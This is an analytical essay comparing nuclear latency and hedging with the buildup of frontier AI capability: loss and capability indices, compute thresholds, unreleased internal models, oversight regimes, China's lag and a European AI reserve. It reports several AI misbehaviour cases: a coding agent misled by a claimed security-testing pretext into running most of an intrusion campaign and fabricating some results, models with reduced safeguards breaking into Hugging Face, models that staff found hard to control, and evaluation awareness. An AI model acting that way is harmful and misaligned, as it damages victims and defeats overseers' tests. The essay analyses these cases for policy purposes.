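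Inspectors have not returned to the sites bombed in 2025. In November 2026 the IAEA was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the year before but never let the agency inspect (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)). The agency did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material (The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026)). Iran says it can't discuss monitoring while it faces military threats (Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026)). Whether or not Iran intends it, the result resembles deterrence by doubt, with the usual risk that an enemy will assume the worst.

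### Does Iran refute latent deterrence?

Brewer concludes that Iran became less secure as its nuclear capability grew from 2023 to 2025. Its program was advanced enough to worry its enemies but still vulnerable, which tempted them to attack. Israel also had excellent intelligence, so it was probably confident that it would detect an attempt to build a bomb in time to stop it.

Brewer regards this as a hard case for Fuhrmann. Iran could make fissile material, and the stakes were high. Iran arguably also met the condition of restraint, because American and Israeli intelligence agreed that Khamenei had not ordered a bomb. If so, latent deterrence should have worked.

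Two months before the June strikes, Fuhrmann had pointed out that some American and Israeli officials believed Iran was bent on building a bomb, which made its promise of restraint worthless and strengthened the case for attacking. If restraint counts only when enemies believe in it, Iran's failure to avoid attack fits the theory. But that condition is hard to test, because a researcher can always take an attack as proof that the attacker didn't believe in the restraint. A fair test would need separate evidence of what rivals believed before the crisis.

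One failure is only weak evidence against a theory that predicts no more than better odds. It supports Volpe's argument more strongly, even though that argument is mainly about winning concessions. Once Iran was days away from having enough material for a bomb, and its scientists were also working on the weapon, it could say little to reassure Israel. Mehta and Whitlark's forecast has also held up. They wrote in 2017 that latency was more likely to harm Iran's economy and security than to help them, though they expected the 2015 agreement to remain in force.

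Some evidence still suggests that latency can protect a state. Israel considered striking Iran's nuclear program in October 2024 but didn't. Brewer attributes this mainly to American pressure, noting that Israel did attack once a new administration in Washington approved. But the earlier administration wanted to avoid a wider war, and a strike could also have led Iran to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty or build a weapon. Iran's latency may therefore have protected it for a time by making American officials wary of a strike, even if it was never enough to deter Israel.

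### What other governments may conclude

In the Texas National Security Review podcast interview *Iran's Nuclear Tightrope* (2026), Brewer is confident that no country will see Iran as a model to copy. That leaves open what other countries would do instead, because a government could avoid Iran's fate by stopping earlier, hiding its program better or getting a bomb sooner.

Analysts disagree even about Iran. *Will Iran Get the Bomb?*, from the British defense institute RUSI, finds it reasonable to assume that Iran has more incentive than ever to seek a weapon. The BESA Center thinks it unlikely that Iran could restart its program successfully. Michael Eisenstadt of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, whose analysis Iran International summarized in October 2025, thought the June strikes could strengthen the advocates of a bomb. He thought they could also make continued hedging more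 attractive, since Iran had learned how exposed it was to sabotage and air attack. These views are partly compatible, because Iran may want a bomb more while being less able to build one.

The Iranian case may have little bearing on states with fewer enemies. Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, still thinks that Germany, the Netherlands and Japan are well placed to benefit from latency, because they can make fissile material and few observers suspect them of building a bomb. He may be right, but all three are also American allies, so if nobody attacks them, it will be hard to tell whether latency or the alliance was the reason. South Korea is in a weaker position, in Fuhrmann's view, because its past enrichment and reprocessing never went beyond laboratory scale. South Korean politicians who want latency would first have to build the plants while allies and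 rivals watched for signs of a weapon.

Saudi Arabia may be about to try something similar. An agreement with the United States in 2026 gave it a path toward enriching uranium at home. Global Security Review's *The Return of Nuclear Hedging* connects the region's growing interest in latency with doubts about American protection. Saudi interest in enrichment is older than the attacks on Iran, so the agreement isn't good evidence that the kingdom learned from them. But Iran lost American consent to its enrichment in 2018, and if Saudi Arabia builds a plant, it will have the consent of the country most able to punish it.

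## How does AI capability build up, and what can outsiders see of it?

Frontier developers make their models more capable by using more chips, training on better data, improving their methods and, increasingly, having AI do part of the research. Outsiders can see many of the data centers and all released models, but for most of what happens in between, they depend on what developers choose to publish. In late 2026, two leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, published more than usual.

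### What goes into a model

A developer's supply of chips limits every other part of its buildup. That supply grows fairly steadily as the developer buys or rents more, though each new data center or generation of chips adds a lot at once. For example, Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, says that Nvidia's Rubin chips calculate 4.4 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, while older chips were only twice as fast. A developer gets this gain only once, when it switches to 8-bit numbers.

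In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Developers measure the result by pretraining loss:

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

N is the number of tokens in a test text that the model was not trained on, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Better prediction means lower loss. GPT-4o has a loss of 0.904 on OpenAI's own code. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, this means the model gave the correct token a probability of about 40 percent on geometric average. GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, has a loss of 0.761, or about 47 percent.

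Pretraining takes roughly six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token. Nesov guesses that some of Anthropic's Claude Opus models use 450 billion parameters at a time and were trained on 60 tokens per parameter, or about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. That would take around three months on the roughly 25,000 chips Nesov has in mind. Pretraining tends to advance in steps because a developer must finish most of such a run to get a new base model.

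In the second stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks such as writing a program, and training strengthens the behavior that earned a good score. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants. A developer can add more RL to an existing base model, so the gains can come in smaller and more frequent increments.

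Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public data and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient and better designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, at most about a millionth of what a frontier model takes, so the proportions may differ at full scale. Methods improve through many small findings, but a developer may apply many of them at once in its next large run.

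AI's own contribution to research is the hardest input to count. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI could help produce a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027. This contribution can compound, since a better model may speed up the research that leads to the next one. Lorica argues that the share of development work done by AI deserves at least as much attention as test scores.

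One stage of training can stall while another advances. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Most of the progress in that period came from reinforcement learning and from reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

A capability index combines many tests into one score, using the exam-scoring method that Smith and Spaniel applied to nuclear proficiency. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), an index for mathematics takes a model's chance of answering a question correctly as

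P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Anthropic has its own version of Epoch AI's general index. The table sets its scores beside pretraining loss, with figures from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press account of Kaplan's post.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
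|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies' losses are not comparable because Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Among the OpenAI models listed, o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and 12 points above GPT-4.5, whose loss is lower. Anyone who had tracked pretraining alone would have thought OpenAI was making no progress while its models improved quickly.

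### How fast capability is growing

Progress has sped up since 2024, at least in some fields. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability. On three of them, the best overall fit was separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times faster than other models. The fourth measure, a set of coding tasks that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well, so the speed-up may be smaller elsewhere.

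Pretraining sped up later, and much more sharply at OpenAI. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed OpenAI's figures for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the newer rate, loss falls about as much in nine months as it would have in five years at the older rate.

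It isn't clear how much of this will last. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers the mundane explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. Mowshowitz also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the bend in the curve could be an artifact of measurement. OpenAI admits that its test text is small.

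Anthropic's figures give some support to the backlog explanation. Its models' loss fell by about 0.020 a year between the first Claude model in March 2023 and Mythos Preview in April 2026, then by about 0.043 a year, roughly twice as fast, up to the November internal model. For released models alone, up to Fable 5.2, the later rate was about 0.022 a year, so the difference almost disappears. (Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 in November, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026; 机器之心 incorrectly gives September.) If AI-assisted research were the main cause of OpenAI's sevenfold change, one would expect a change closer to that size at Anthropic.

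Capability scores did not speed up to match the improvement in OpenAI's loss. METR researchers later suggested that the mismatch might arise because models differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this as a hypothesis from a lightly reviewed note. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of comments, the blogger nostalgebraist has since argued that each company's scores sped up only once. On this account, OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic took up large-scale RL later. If so, coding agents need not have caused the late-2025 speed-up.

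The evidence therefore supports a doubling or tripling of the pace since 2024 better than a sevenfold increase. But the newer pretraining trend could still matter a great deal if it continues. Davidmanheim quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative capabilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing what they will be. OpenAI's best unreleased model was at 0.732 in November 2026. At the recent rate, the company would reach 0.70 in two to three months.

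### Why compute has become a weak measure

Regulators adopted compute as a measure because developers can estimate it before training starts and because large amounts of it require many chips. California and New York both set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ training operations.

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, some of them far less, including models that had advanced the frontier. backslashN notes that this compute count covers RL as well as pretraining. Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish says in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute the company's models take, and that much of the recent gain came from better algorithms.

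The measure fails because what a training run achieves depends roughly on effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by how efficiently the developer uses them. If methods become three times as efficient, a model that needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations needs only 10²⁶, and the next improvement takes it below the legal threshold. A fixed threshold therefore allows more capability every year. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier in future without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ operations, even if it didn't limit the speed of its research.

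Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. That would cover more of today's models, including more of Anthropic's own, but efficiency gains would make it less effective in the same way. McCandlish wants rules to be based on what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as on the size of training runs.

The finding also weakens proposals to verify international agreements by monitoring large clusters of chips. One such proposal, Plan A, assumed that developers could safely publish their algorithms because inspectors would monitor every cluster big enough to exploit them. backslashN worries that this assumption no longer holds. Nesov is less alarmed, noting that "most" is consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more than 10²⁶. If only those models have the dangerous abilities, inspectors could still look for the clusters that train them. Outsiders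 cannot settle this because Anthropic has not published a figure for each model.

Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning. A developer's total stock of chips probably still indicates fairly well whether it can compete at the frontier, but the size of a single training run is a poor guide to how capable the resulting model is.

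### What developers keep inside

The most capable models are not public. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, dated August, September and November 2026. The September model scored 181.8 on Anthropic's index, higher than Fable 5.2, which the company released in November. The November model, the strongest in internal deployment at Anthropic, scored 186.3, which is 6.9 points above Fable 5.2. Anthropic's public Fable models gained 9.5 points from June to November, or about 1.9 a month, so that lead equals between three and four months of progress. By the same kind of estimate, OpenAI's unreleased model is about two months ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in pretraining, but OpenAI has not given a capability score for it.

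Employees describe a bigger difference between internal and public models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, draws on more than two dozen sources. According to the summary in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026), they described systems far more capable than anything public, which were difficult or sometimes impossible to control even in internal tests. This may be compatible with a smaller difference in average scores, because an average can hide a large advance in one field, such as cybersecurity. The sources may also have had newer models in mind. Some staff want to keep future frontier models for internal use only, which would widen the gap between what exists and what outsiders can test.

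Companies chose to disclose these figures. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's losses gives competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but judges shared safety measures more urgent. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits, based partly on loss, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models.

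Such a limit would give developers a reason to make pretraining loss look worse than it is. 机器之心 lists ways Kaplan thinks they could do this without harming the finished product, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining. Customers don't choose products by pretraining loss, so a poor figure would barely affect sales. To fake a low capability score, a developer would have to either sell a worse product or lie, and an auditor could catch the lie.

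Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who could test internal models directly, with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has also suggested waiting some days after finishing a new model before using it for AI research, to leave time for tests. These are the most concrete plans so far for overseeing internal deployment. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when someone is evaluating them, so even full access may reveal less as models improve.

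### What governments can see

American officials mostly learn about a model around the time of its release. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the resulting system as licensing in practice.

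The government evidently has more power over developers than the word "voluntary" suggests. It sees less of internal models, because a model that a company never plans to release has no release date to count the 30 days from. The public sees even less. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

On 29 September the heads of several leading AI companies signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to which the auditor reports. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls it industry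 self-regulation. Under the accord, directors could learn more about their companies' internal models without officials learning anything.

State laws create firmer duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires incident reports within 72 hours.

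An incident report comes after something has gone wrong, and a framework describes how a company intends to behave, so neither gives officials a regular measure of capability. The compute threshold leaves another gap. McCandlish said that an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had escaped regulation because the rules relied on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

### How close the followers are

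Outsiders can measure capability most easily when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set in training, because anyone with enough chips can then run and test the model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka estimated from test scores that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI had estimated that open models lagged by six to seven months in cybersecurity, so a general score can make trailing models look closer than they are in a particular field.

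Raschka's estimate is based on public models. Adding Anthropic's internal lead of three to four months means the best open-weight model was six or seven months behind the best model known to exist. That figure assumes the open-weight model's developer has nothing better in reserve, but Chinese companies may hold back models too. Judging how far apart the leading developers are would require knowing what each has not released.

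## Which parts of the hedging account fit AI?

Someone who compares AI with nuclear hedging could be making one of two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that frontier developers drift toward dangerous capability through many ordinary decisions, without ever deciding to acquire it. The second is that countries with no frontier developer could keep a reserve capacity and expand it in an emergency.

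Writers on AI strategy have applied the idea of latency mainly to followers. No published study appears to have tested the claim about leaders against each feature of hedging, so the judgments about it here are inferences from the nuclear and AI records.

### Do frontier developers drift?

If AI followed the hedging pattern, its history should look different from the one that bomb-decision studies describe.

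| Feature | Hedging pattern | Bomb-decision pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Dual use | Capability grows inside work with an ordinary civilian purpose | A separate weapons program appears |
| Growth in small steps | Many modest approvals raise the level | Leaders decide, and then the effort jumps |
| Unclear threshold | Observers disagree about how close is close enough | A definite event, such as a test, marks success |
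| Postponed decision | Leaders pay to keep the option open and put off using it | A leader makes the choice at a moment historians can date |

AI fits the hedging pattern best on dual use. States often want to limit a military technology without giving up its civilian uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines this dilemma for arms control in general. In their writing on AI for Perry World House and RAND, Vaynman and Volpe contrast AI with nuclear technology, which has visible plants and a narrow range of uses. Civilian and military AI are deeply integrated and often work in the same way.

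*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group told a commercial coding agent that the work was defensive security testing, then had it carry out an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical operations against about 30 organizations. Few of the intrusions succeeded, and the agent made up some of its results. Still, the group could run the campaign with a product made for programmers, without building a cyberweapon.

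A country that hedges finds it harder to deny seeking a bomb as it gets closer to having one. But an AI developer's commercial reason for building a coding model gets stronger as the model becomes more dangerous, because a more capable model is also worth more to ordinary customers.

The evidence on whether AI capability grows in small steps is mixed. Developers can add reinforcement learning a little at a time, but new base models bring larger jumps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reports that over 18 months the best public models went from almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company's network to completing more than half of it. This improvement was fast, but it came through a series of product releases.

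Steady growth in AI capability can still have sudden effects. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, give the example of a military plan that looks good for eight moves and fails on the ninth. A planner who can see only eight moves ahead will fall into the trap, while one who can see nine will avoid it and can set similar traps for others. Planning depth may therefore improve slowly and still produce a sudden advantage. Pruet and colleagues argue that a country that is behind has little reason to attack if AI's benefits appear gradually, but more reason if they appear abruptly. The hedging pattern therefore fits the way developers build capability better than it fits what rivals may have to fear from it.

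The threshold is even less clear for AI than for nuclear weapons. People argue about when a state becomes latent, but they agree on what a bomb is. For AI, they also disagree about the endpoint. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) puts it at a model that surpasses human scientists in every field. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, puts it at AI that can improve itself without human help or can help someone carry out a biological attack. A developer might reach one of these endpoints long before the other. Because the endpoint is disputed, a developer's level of capability is easier to study than a date of acquisition, and nobody can say with confidence that a developer has stopped short of the endpoint.

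Sarah Kreps, in the Perry World House and RAND collection, thinks this ambiguous period is the main danger because states may misjudge one another's progress. If Kreps is right, AI's resemblance to nuclear latency is a source of risk. Kreps suggests that faster and more open development could be more stable. In the same collection, Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed makes developers cut corners on safety.

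The postponed decision is the part of the hedging account that fits AI worst. Sweden's government paid for research but refused to take the next step. Several frontier developers, by contrast, have already chosen their goal of building AI that outperforms people at most tasks. They have postponed only narrower decisions, such as when to release a model or what safeguards to require.

Governments are better candidates for this feature. The think tank IFP, for example, advises the United States to "create option value" for later cooperation with China by drafting joint guidelines and preparing ways to verify them. This resembles Erlander's policy of delay, which helped opponents of a Swedish bomb because Sweden would not have one unless it decided to build it. Delay in setting limits on AI instead helps those who want more capability, because developers keep building while governments wait.

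Calling a buildup "drift" can also obscure decisions that people made. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in what the company believed was an isolated test environment, had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Much of the press said the models had gone rogue, but Woodward and Rogoyski object that people had chosen to reduce the safeguards and had failed to isolate the test. People likewise approve every data center and training run. It is more defensible to claim only that a developer can acquire a dangerous capability without anyone there deciding to acquire it.

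### China's AI effort, coded in two ways

The choice between the two approaches affects how a researcher fills in a dataset. China is a good test because it is the closest follower of the United States and its companies publish many of their models. The table codes China's effort first by Singh and Way's stages (explore, pursue, acquire) and then as a level. The coding is illustrative and does not come from a published dataset.

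| Date | Stage | Level |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Explore, if a plan for the whole economy counts | No common measure |
| 2023 | Pursue, if a private company's aim counts | Index scores for leading Chinese models begin |
| July 2026 | Acquire, if one success in ten counts | About 7 months behind the United States |
| December 2026 | No change | About 3 months behind the best public models |

The dates for the stages are all uncertain. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, but the plan covered everything from factories to defense. Dating an effort to build dangerous AI from that plan would be like dating a Japanese bomb program from the Atomic Energy Basic Law of 1955.

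The start of pursuit is no easier to date. DeepSeek, a private company, set out in 2023 to build AI as capable as people. Modern War Institute describes how other Chinese laboratories built on DeepSeek's innovations within months and released competitive models of their own. Jo and Gartzke's main rule, which relies on authorization from a head of government, doesn't help because a company can start without it.

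The date on which China acquired the capability depends on how the capability is defined. On 23 July 2026, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten. In a separate test on 41 flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, the most serious result, while the best closed models did so about 20 times. A researcher could use this assessment to code China either as having acquired the capability or as not having acquired it.

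A compute threshold would give a clearer answer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts a country as having no frontier developer if, by published outside estimates of training compute, no company based there had trained a model at California's frontier threshold by 30 July 2026. This rule is easy to check, but most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less compute than the threshold. A country could therefore host a company with models as good as those and still count as having no frontier developer.

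The levels record more of what changed, but they are less reliable than they look. The seven-month estimate comes from Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, and the three-month estimate comes from Raschka's calculation. They use different sets of tests, so the two estimates don't establish that China is catching up. Neither includes unreleased models.

A short lag may also depend on access to the leader's models. According to *AI breakout time*, Chinese companies rely heavily on distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A country that is three months behind could therefore fall much further behind if it lost that access. Sagan made a similar point about nuclear technology when he distinguished latency from self-sufficiency.

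Levels can also rise for years without showing whether officials asked for the increase or could direct the companies' chips in a crisis. To measure the ability to direct chips, Pruet and colleagues propose "Compute Mobilization Latency", the time between a government's decision to use computing power for a national purpose and when it becomes available. Nobody seems to have estimated this for China, and without an estimate, a researcher who codes only the lag would treat a private company's success as the state's own capability.

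### Europe's proposed reserve

Ward-Jackson and McBride explicitly advocate the claim about followers. In May 2026 they proposed "AI latency" for Europe as a middle way between building everything at home and relying on foreign suppliers. They consider full independence unaffordable, citing an estimate that a European technology stack would take $300 billion and a decade of investment. But if Europe only adopted foreign AI, it would have nothing to fall back on in a crisis.

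They suggest starting with a coalition of willing countries, each of which would need a national center of expertise in open models, such as the company Mistral in France. The plan has five elements:

1. A flagship program to distill, adapt and keep updating the best open-weight models. Singapore's SEA-LION program, which builds on foreign open models, is the example to follow.
2. Shared data and enough computing power on European soil for serious pretraining.
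3. People who understand every stage of making a model, from preparing data to testing safety.
4. Governments that buy some open-source AI and routinely practice switching between suppliers.
5. An agreed trigger for expanding all this into a full-scale effort to build a general-purpose model.

In nuclear policy terms, this is hedging, because Europe would deliberately build the capacity to keep an option open. Ward-Jackson and McBride take Japan as their model, but Japan is a better example of the result than of the method, because its plutonium came mostly from energy policy and it neglected weapon design. West Germany's insurance hedging is arguably a closer precedent, and Narang's formula for it, "explicitly in the future if X happens", almost describes the fifth element.

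West Germany could have decided alone whether a trigger had occurred, but the members of a European coalition would have to agree. Ward-Jackson and McBride suggest triggers such as sudden export restrictions or a loss of access that affects critical sectors. They also want a commitment like NATO's Article 5, under which an attack on one member counts as an attack on all. Without such a commitment, they expect the coalition to be paralysed. Sweden and Switzerland never settled a similar disagreement at home, and neither built a bomb.

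The proposal was tested a month after it appeared, when the United States forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that the order required a license only for foreign users. The company couldn't quickly separate them from American users, so it turned the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

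This confirms the danger, but also shows how hard it would be to write a good trigger. The cutoff qualified as a sudden export restriction, yet it lasted 19 days and affected Americans too. If the coalition had responded by starting a large training run, the models would have been back long before the run finished, but waiting to see whether the cutoff would last would have lost time in a real emergency. The fourth element, practice at switching suppliers, would have been much more useful in June than the fifth.

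### Could Europe build an adequate model in time?

In an emergency, Europe would have two options, the quicker of which is to run an open-weight model that somebody has already trained. Hatz notes that the release of model weights has no direct nuclear parallel. It makes an AI reserve much easier to build than a nuclear one, because weights, unlike plutonium, can be downloaded. The best open-weight model is only months behind the frontier, but it is Chinese. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that relying on open-weight models is both more effective and more politically exposed than people usually assume. A supplier could stop publishing new weights, though Europe would keep any it had already copied.

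The slow option is to train a model from scratch. Finke reports that the fastest frontier data center so far took about four months to build, and that the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt data center allows twelve. With three more months for pretraining, Europe would need 7 to 15 months, before any reinforcement learning. In that time, at the recent pace of Anthropic's public models, the frontier would rise by 13 to 29 points on the company's capability index. For comparison, GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart. These rough figures suggest that most of the plan's value lies in having the chips beforehand, which would reduce the wait to the training itself.

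Europe would have to keep improving its reserve just to stay the same distance behind the leaders. A nuclear hedger doesn't face this problem, because a bomb that would have worked in 1960 would still have been devastating in 1970. Sweden's estimate of the plutonium it needed even fell while it waited.

Whether an older model is good enough depends on its use. A hospital or tax office that only needs to keep working can manage with last year's model. Businesses may not be able to, because their rivals will have better ones. Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that margins in economic and strategic competition could become so thin that even a slightly inferior system loses, as already happens in high-frequency trading. In cyber defense, too, how good a model needs to be depends on the attacker's model. However, Woodward and Rogoyski find that most successful intrusions still result from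 basic security failures, which a country can fix without a frontier model.

Leicht favors a more ambitious approach in which allied democracies would build frontier models together for about $500 billion over four years, according to a summary by Reed. In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, Leicht also warns that governments with the strongest models may refuse to share them even with close allies. If Leicht is right about the margins, AI latency would protect public services but not economies. Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that most countries could compete at the frontier instead, since two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier systems and the cost of leading multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year.

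Other advice to middle powers has the same aim but doesn't use nuclear terms. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) advises them to keep enough capacity to have a choice between the United States and China, without trying to match them at everything or cutting themselves off. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) uses the word "hedging" for South Korea's efforts to avoid committing itself to either power. A country can hedge between patrons in this way without being able to build a model.

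Ward-Jackson and McBride also say that latency would bring deterrence, though they don't explain how. The most likely mechanism is bargaining. A supplier gains less by cutting off a customer that can switch, and it may lose the business for good. Threatening to switch suppliers is more modest than threatening to build a bomb, but it is less likely to provoke an attack, because no country's survival depends on preventing Europe from running a competent language model.

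### Can an AI breakout time be defined?

Nuclear breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough material for one bomb, given the uranium and centrifuges it has. Several proposals for limiting AI need a similar measure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, uses the term and would lengthen breakout time by destroying chips. *AI breakout time* develops the idea furthest. Following the example of the 2015 agreement with Iran, it would define a pause by how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the best permitted model to a dangerous one, rather than by what the best permitted model can do.

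The essay recommends a target breakout time of two to three years, because estimates would be so uncertain that a nominal three years might really be one. Its writer thinks AI is only one to two years from improving itself without help, so freezing AI at today's level would fall short. The pause would also require destroying some existing models, including GPT-6, and limiting chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) had already raised the possibility that countries might have to go back to weaker models, because breakout may be very short even with few chips if AI can do AI research. But proving that nobody kept a copy of a deleted model would be much harder for inspectors than weighing uranium before it leaves a country.

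The essay says that each AI advance speeds up the next, while every pound of enriched uranium takes the same work. The claim about uranium is true of quantity but misleading about purity, because the last stretch to high purity goes fastest. AI differs because a better model can help improve the methods for training the next one, whereas enriched uranium doesn't help anyone build centrifuges. Engineers can calculate how much enrichment work remains, but nobody has a comparable formula for AI research.

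Suppose a team has a year's work left at its present speed. If its effective computing power doubles every six months, the work will take about seven and a half months. If it doubles every three months, the work will take less than six. To estimate the time left, an inspector would have to know the growth rate as well as the number of chips, and much of that growth may come from better methods.

Gan avoids the disputed finishing line by measuring something else, the time a follower would need to catch a leader that has stopped:

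T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

G is the gap in capability, a is the follower's monthly progress from its own research, and δ is the share of the remaining gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. Suppose a follower is six months behind, and learning from the leader at first gives it about four times as much progress as its own research. It needs about twelve months to catch up, because it has less to copy as the gap shrinks.

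In Gan's fuller model, chips double every six months and keep accumulating during a pause. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two, even if both sides obey the rules. The less time a country has to respond to cheating, the more monitoring it needs. After about 19 months in Gan's example, the necessary monitoring costs more than the countries gain from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring would delay that point to about 32 months. Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so the direction of change is more reliable than the number of months.

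Catch-up time is the more workable definition because the paused model is a fixed target. But it measures when a follower would overtake a leader, not when anyone would have dangerous AI. A country could be a year from catching up and a month from a model that helps build biological weapons, or the other way round. Measuring time to danger would require a separate estimate for each danger, probably given as a range.

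Some of the inputs to AI are measurable. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, report that about 99 percent of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centers that countries could declare. Methods are harder to inspect, and according to an article in War on the Rocks, access to sites that mix permitted and forbidden work can also expose weaknesses that a rival could exploit.

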